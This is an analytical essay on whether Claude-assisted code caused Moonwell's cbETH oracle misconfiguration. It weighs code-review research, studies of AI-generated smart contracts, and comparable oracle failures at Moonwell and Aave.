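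"Hack" was a loose word for what happened, because the liquidators called functions that Moonwell leaves open to everyone, at the price Moonwell's own oracle gave them. Whether the code was "vibe-coded" is harder to judge. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) separates vibe coding, where AI agents take over much of the authorship and oversight, from AI-assisted programming, where people remain the main authors and decision-makers. Moonwell's pull request went through human review, which sounds more like AI-assisted programming. But the contributor may still have accepted Claude's work without reading it and relied on reviewers to do so, and the pace of 1,000 commits a week makes that easier to believe. The label stuck anyway, and Harrison was still using it in August.

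The stronger version of the claim also remains in the OECD database, which classifies the case as an "AI Incident", its term for harm that has already happened. According to the reasoning on the page, a human developer could have made the error, but the case still counts because AI-assisted coding "played a role". A case can meet that standard without anyone showing that the AI made the mistake. The page labels both this reasoning and its summary as AI-generated, and a notice tells readers not to report either as the OECD's official view. The entry is therefore poor evidence that Claude was at fault.

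Moonwell declined to comment to the news site Decrypt. The coverage quotes no statement from Anthropic.

### Does tidy code put reviewers at ease?

Patrick Collins of Cyfrin, a smart contract security firm, had a better argument for blaming AI. "AI is really good at convincing you that your code is good," he wrote in a post quoted by Rekt, comparing it to a fast, clever recent graduate who will lose you millions. On this view, AI could be to blame even if somebody else chose the feed, because Claude's other changes may have made the pull request look careful and led reviewers to relax and miss the mistake.

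The argument has to be indirect because the faulty entry itself had no polish. The name of a price feed in a configuration file looks the same whether a person or an AI typed it. The changes that Rekt credits to Claude are consistent with the argument, since they are small defensive fixes that suggest a careful author. But the published accounts do not quote any reviewers, so there is no direct evidence that the fixes swayed them.

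Rekt also suggests, less convincingly, that a human developer looking at a cbETH price of $1.12 might sense that something was off, while an AI would not. The file contained the feed's name but no price, so a person or an AI would have had to run the code to see $1.12. Human reviewers read the same file and noticed nothing wrong either.

In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues tested part of Collins's idea. They asked 32 software practitioners to review four short Python files while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as the work of a made-up AI tool. They rotated the labels so that some participants saw a passage labelled and others saw it unlabelled. Participants spent longer on labelled passages, up to 60% longer when the code was complex. The length of their eye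 movements, which the researchers used as a measure of thoroughness, hardly changed.

So a label saying "AI wrote this" did not make reviewers careless, and may have made them more careful. This only partly answers Collins, because he was talking about how AI code looks, and the experiment kept the code the same and varied the label. The researchers planted faults in the files but did not measure who found them, so nobody knows whether the extra time helped. At Moonwell, the credit to Claude was in a commit message, which a reviewer reading the changed files could easily have missed.

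Evidence of how people work outside the laboratory gives Collins better support. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 24 developers at a large software company and a survey of 2,590. Developers reported that AI-assisted authors send them more and larger pull requests, and that the load can lead to shallow or skipped reviews. Of those who answered a question about their own focus, 71% agreed that they now look more at higher-level matters such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed. Some interviewees were comfortable with this because they trusted an AI reviewer to deal with low-level defects.

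That division of labour could easily have let the Moonwell error through, because the design of pull request 578 was sound and the fault was one name in a list. If the human reviewers concentrated on the design and trusted Copilot with the details, nobody who knew how cbETH works was checking that entry. That they worked this way is a guess. The survey is also limited evidence, because it collected developers' impressions and did not count the bugs they missed. The developers who used AI for reviewing did not report less trouble keeping up, so adding another automated reviewer is probably not enough to fix the problem.

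The contributor who used Claude had the most reason to trust it. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites work by Ji and colleagues, who found that developers over-trust generated code, skip critical review and rate it as more secure than human-written code despite evidence to the contrary. If the contributor over-trusted Claude's code in this way, they did so before any reviewer saw the pull request.

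### Should the author matter at all?

Mikko Ohtamaa answered that integration tests should catch this kind of error whoever makes it. He seems right about what would have prevented the loss, but this doesn't settle whether AI makes such errors more common. A team that uses AI to triple its output may also triple the number of mistakes that reach its tests, in which case a missing test would do more harm than before.

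Protos reports that Ohtamaa also pointed out that Claude can write these tests itself. But an author who makes a mistake in the code may repeat it in the test, which is one reason teams like to have somebody else write the tests.

Fraser Edwards, chief executive of the digital-identity company cheqd, concluded from this that teams should treat AI-written code as untrusted input and keep generating code separate from validating it. *Evaluating the Vulnerability Landscape of LLM-Generated Smart Contracts* (Do, Sohrabi and Ul Hassan, 2026) also recommends treating such code as untrusted.

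Moonwell already nominally separated writing code from validating it, since Copilot and human reviewers examined work that Claude had helped to write. Separate validation was not enough without an independent price for cbETH, such as the old oracle's.

Edwards's rule also requires a team to know which code came from an AI. If the contributor typed `cbETHETH_ORACLE` by hand, a stricter process for AI-written code would not have caught it. Distrusting every change to a contract that holds other people's money would solve this problem, and would make Edwards's recommendation much the same as Ohtamaa's.

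### Price failures with no reported AI

Moonwell lost more money to bad prices in the four months before February 2026 than it lost to the cbETH error, and nobody has reported that AI played a part in the earlier incidents.

On 10 October 2025, during a market crash, the price feeds for three tokens (AERO, VIRTUAL and MORPHO) fell below the prices on exchanges. Anthias Labs' *Moonwell Oracle Exploit Timeline* describes how an attacker took a flash loan, which must be repaid within the same transaction, posted the money on Moonwell as collateral, borrowed the underpriced tokens, and sold them for more than the flash loan. The attacker could borrow tokens that Moonwell valued at up to 85–88% of the collateral, so the trade worked only if the exchange price was at least 14–18% above the feed. The attacker repeated the process many times, and Moonwell was left with about $1.7 million of bad debt,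 by Fechuky's figure.

The wrsETH error of 4 November set the price too high rather than too low. The Chainlink feed priced one token at about $5.8 billion, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell accrues almost $3.7 million of bad debt after oracle malfunction*. (Behnke (2025), in *Explained*, gives $5.8 million, which is too low by a factor of a thousand.) Within 30 seconds, an attacker had deposited 0.02 wrsETH, normally worth about $70, and borrowed 20 wstETH against it. The attacker repeated this, making about $1 million and leaving $3.7 million of bad debt.

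The November and February errors can't have been the same mistake, though Rekt describes both as a missing ETH/USD multiplier. Leaving out the dollar price of ether makes a token look thousands of times too cheap, but in November wrsETH looked more than a million times too expensive. Had the mistakes been the same, they would have been excellent evidence against blaming AI, since Moonwell would have made the identical error three months earlier with no sign of AI involvement.

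Rekt's total of $7.8 million for the three incidents is also wrong. Its own figures of $1.7 million, $3.7 million and $1.78 million add up to about $7.2 million. Three-quarters of that comes from incidents that predate the pull request with Claude's name on it.

A much closer match comes from another lending protocol, Aave. Aave caps the exchange rate it will accept for wstETH, and calculates the cap from a past rate and the time elapsed since. An automated program run by the risk firm Chaos Labs updates these two values. LlamaRisk's *Post-Mortem* (2026) explains what went wrong when the program made its first update on 10 March 2026. The program set the date to match the rate from seven days earlier, but it could not store that rate at once because the contract lets the stored rate rise by at most 3% every three days. The mismatched pair produced a cap below the true exchange rate. Aave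 therefore undervalued wstETH by about 2.85%, which triggered some $26.6 million of liquidations. The Block's *Aave suffers oracle glitch, triggering $26 million in unfair wstETH liquidations* (2026) counts 34 affected accounts and about 10,938 wstETH, and reports that Aave's users would be compensated.

This error, like Moonwell's, was in the configuration of a staked-ether token's price. LlamaRisk, another risk firm that works for Aave, argues that it was entirely reproducible and that a simulation on a fork of the live blockchain would have exposed it. Ohtamaa had made nearly the same point about Moonwell three weeks earlier. LlamaRisk had an interest in making the gap in oversight look wide, because it was asking for the power to co-sign such updates.

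These comparisons show that lenders can misprice tokens without anyone blaming an AI, but they don't rule out that AI was involved. LlamaRisk complains that outsiders cannot inspect the code behind the Chaos Labs program, so they also cannot tell who or what wrote it. The October and November failures began with the feeds, so they are good evidence of Moonwell's lack of price checks but little evidence of how often its developers connect the wrong feed when working without AI.

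The attack of 27 August 2026 was even less like a configuration error. According to Harrison, the attacker reportedly spent $7 million buying MAMO, a thinly traded token that Moonwell accepted as collateral, and borrowed other assets against the inflated price. The attacker then sold the MAMO at an estimated loss of $3.8 million but held $8.7 million from the borrowed assets, which would leave a profit of about $4.9 million. Because someone was actually paying the high price, a test comparing an old feed with a new one would have found nothing wrong. Moonwell could protect against this kind of attack by limiting how much anyone can borrow against a token whose price is so easy to move.

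### How often do AI-written contracts contain errors?

If AI-written contracts were much worse than human ones, that would be some reason to suspect Claude even without the prompts. Do and colleagues measured the AI side of this comparison. They had three models write contracts from 34 short descriptions, worded as a junior developer might word them, and repeated the exercise ten times. They ran the resulting 1,033 contracts through Slither, which scans Solidity code for known patterns of weakness. Slither found at least one weakness in 47.4% of the contracts from GPT-4.1, 53.2% of those from Gemini 2.5 and over 75% of those from Claude Sonnet 4.5.

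The figure for Claude looks damning, but most of it comes from length. Sonnet's contracts averaged 222 lines, against 33 for GPT-4.1 and 59 for Gemini. Dividing the weaknesses by the lines of code reverses the order:

| | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaknesses found | 232 | 294 | 564 |
| Weaknesses per 1,000 lines | 19.8 | 13.8 | 8.1 |
| High-severity weaknesses | 24 | 41 | 16 |

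Do and colleagues did not scan any human-written contracts for comparison, so their percentages cannot show that AI does worse than people. The models were also older than the one used at Moonwell, and they wrote each contract in one attempt with no review. For software in general, *VibeGuard* (2026) cites CodeRabbit's measurement of 1.7 times as many issues in AI-generated code as in human-written code. That is a reason to be more careful with AI-written code, though CodeRabbit has an interest in the number being high because it sells AI code review.

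Neither measurement has much bearing on a wrong price feed. Do and colleagues note that Slither looks for the signatures of vulnerable code and cannot detect complex or market-based flaws. *VibeGuard* similarly faults nearly all the research it surveys for counting flaws in program logic and leaving out configuration. Its example is a leak of Claude Code's source caused by a mistake in the packaging settings rather than in the application code. Slither would almost certainly not have flagged Moonwell's cbETH entry, because `cbETHETH_ORACLE` named a real, working feed.
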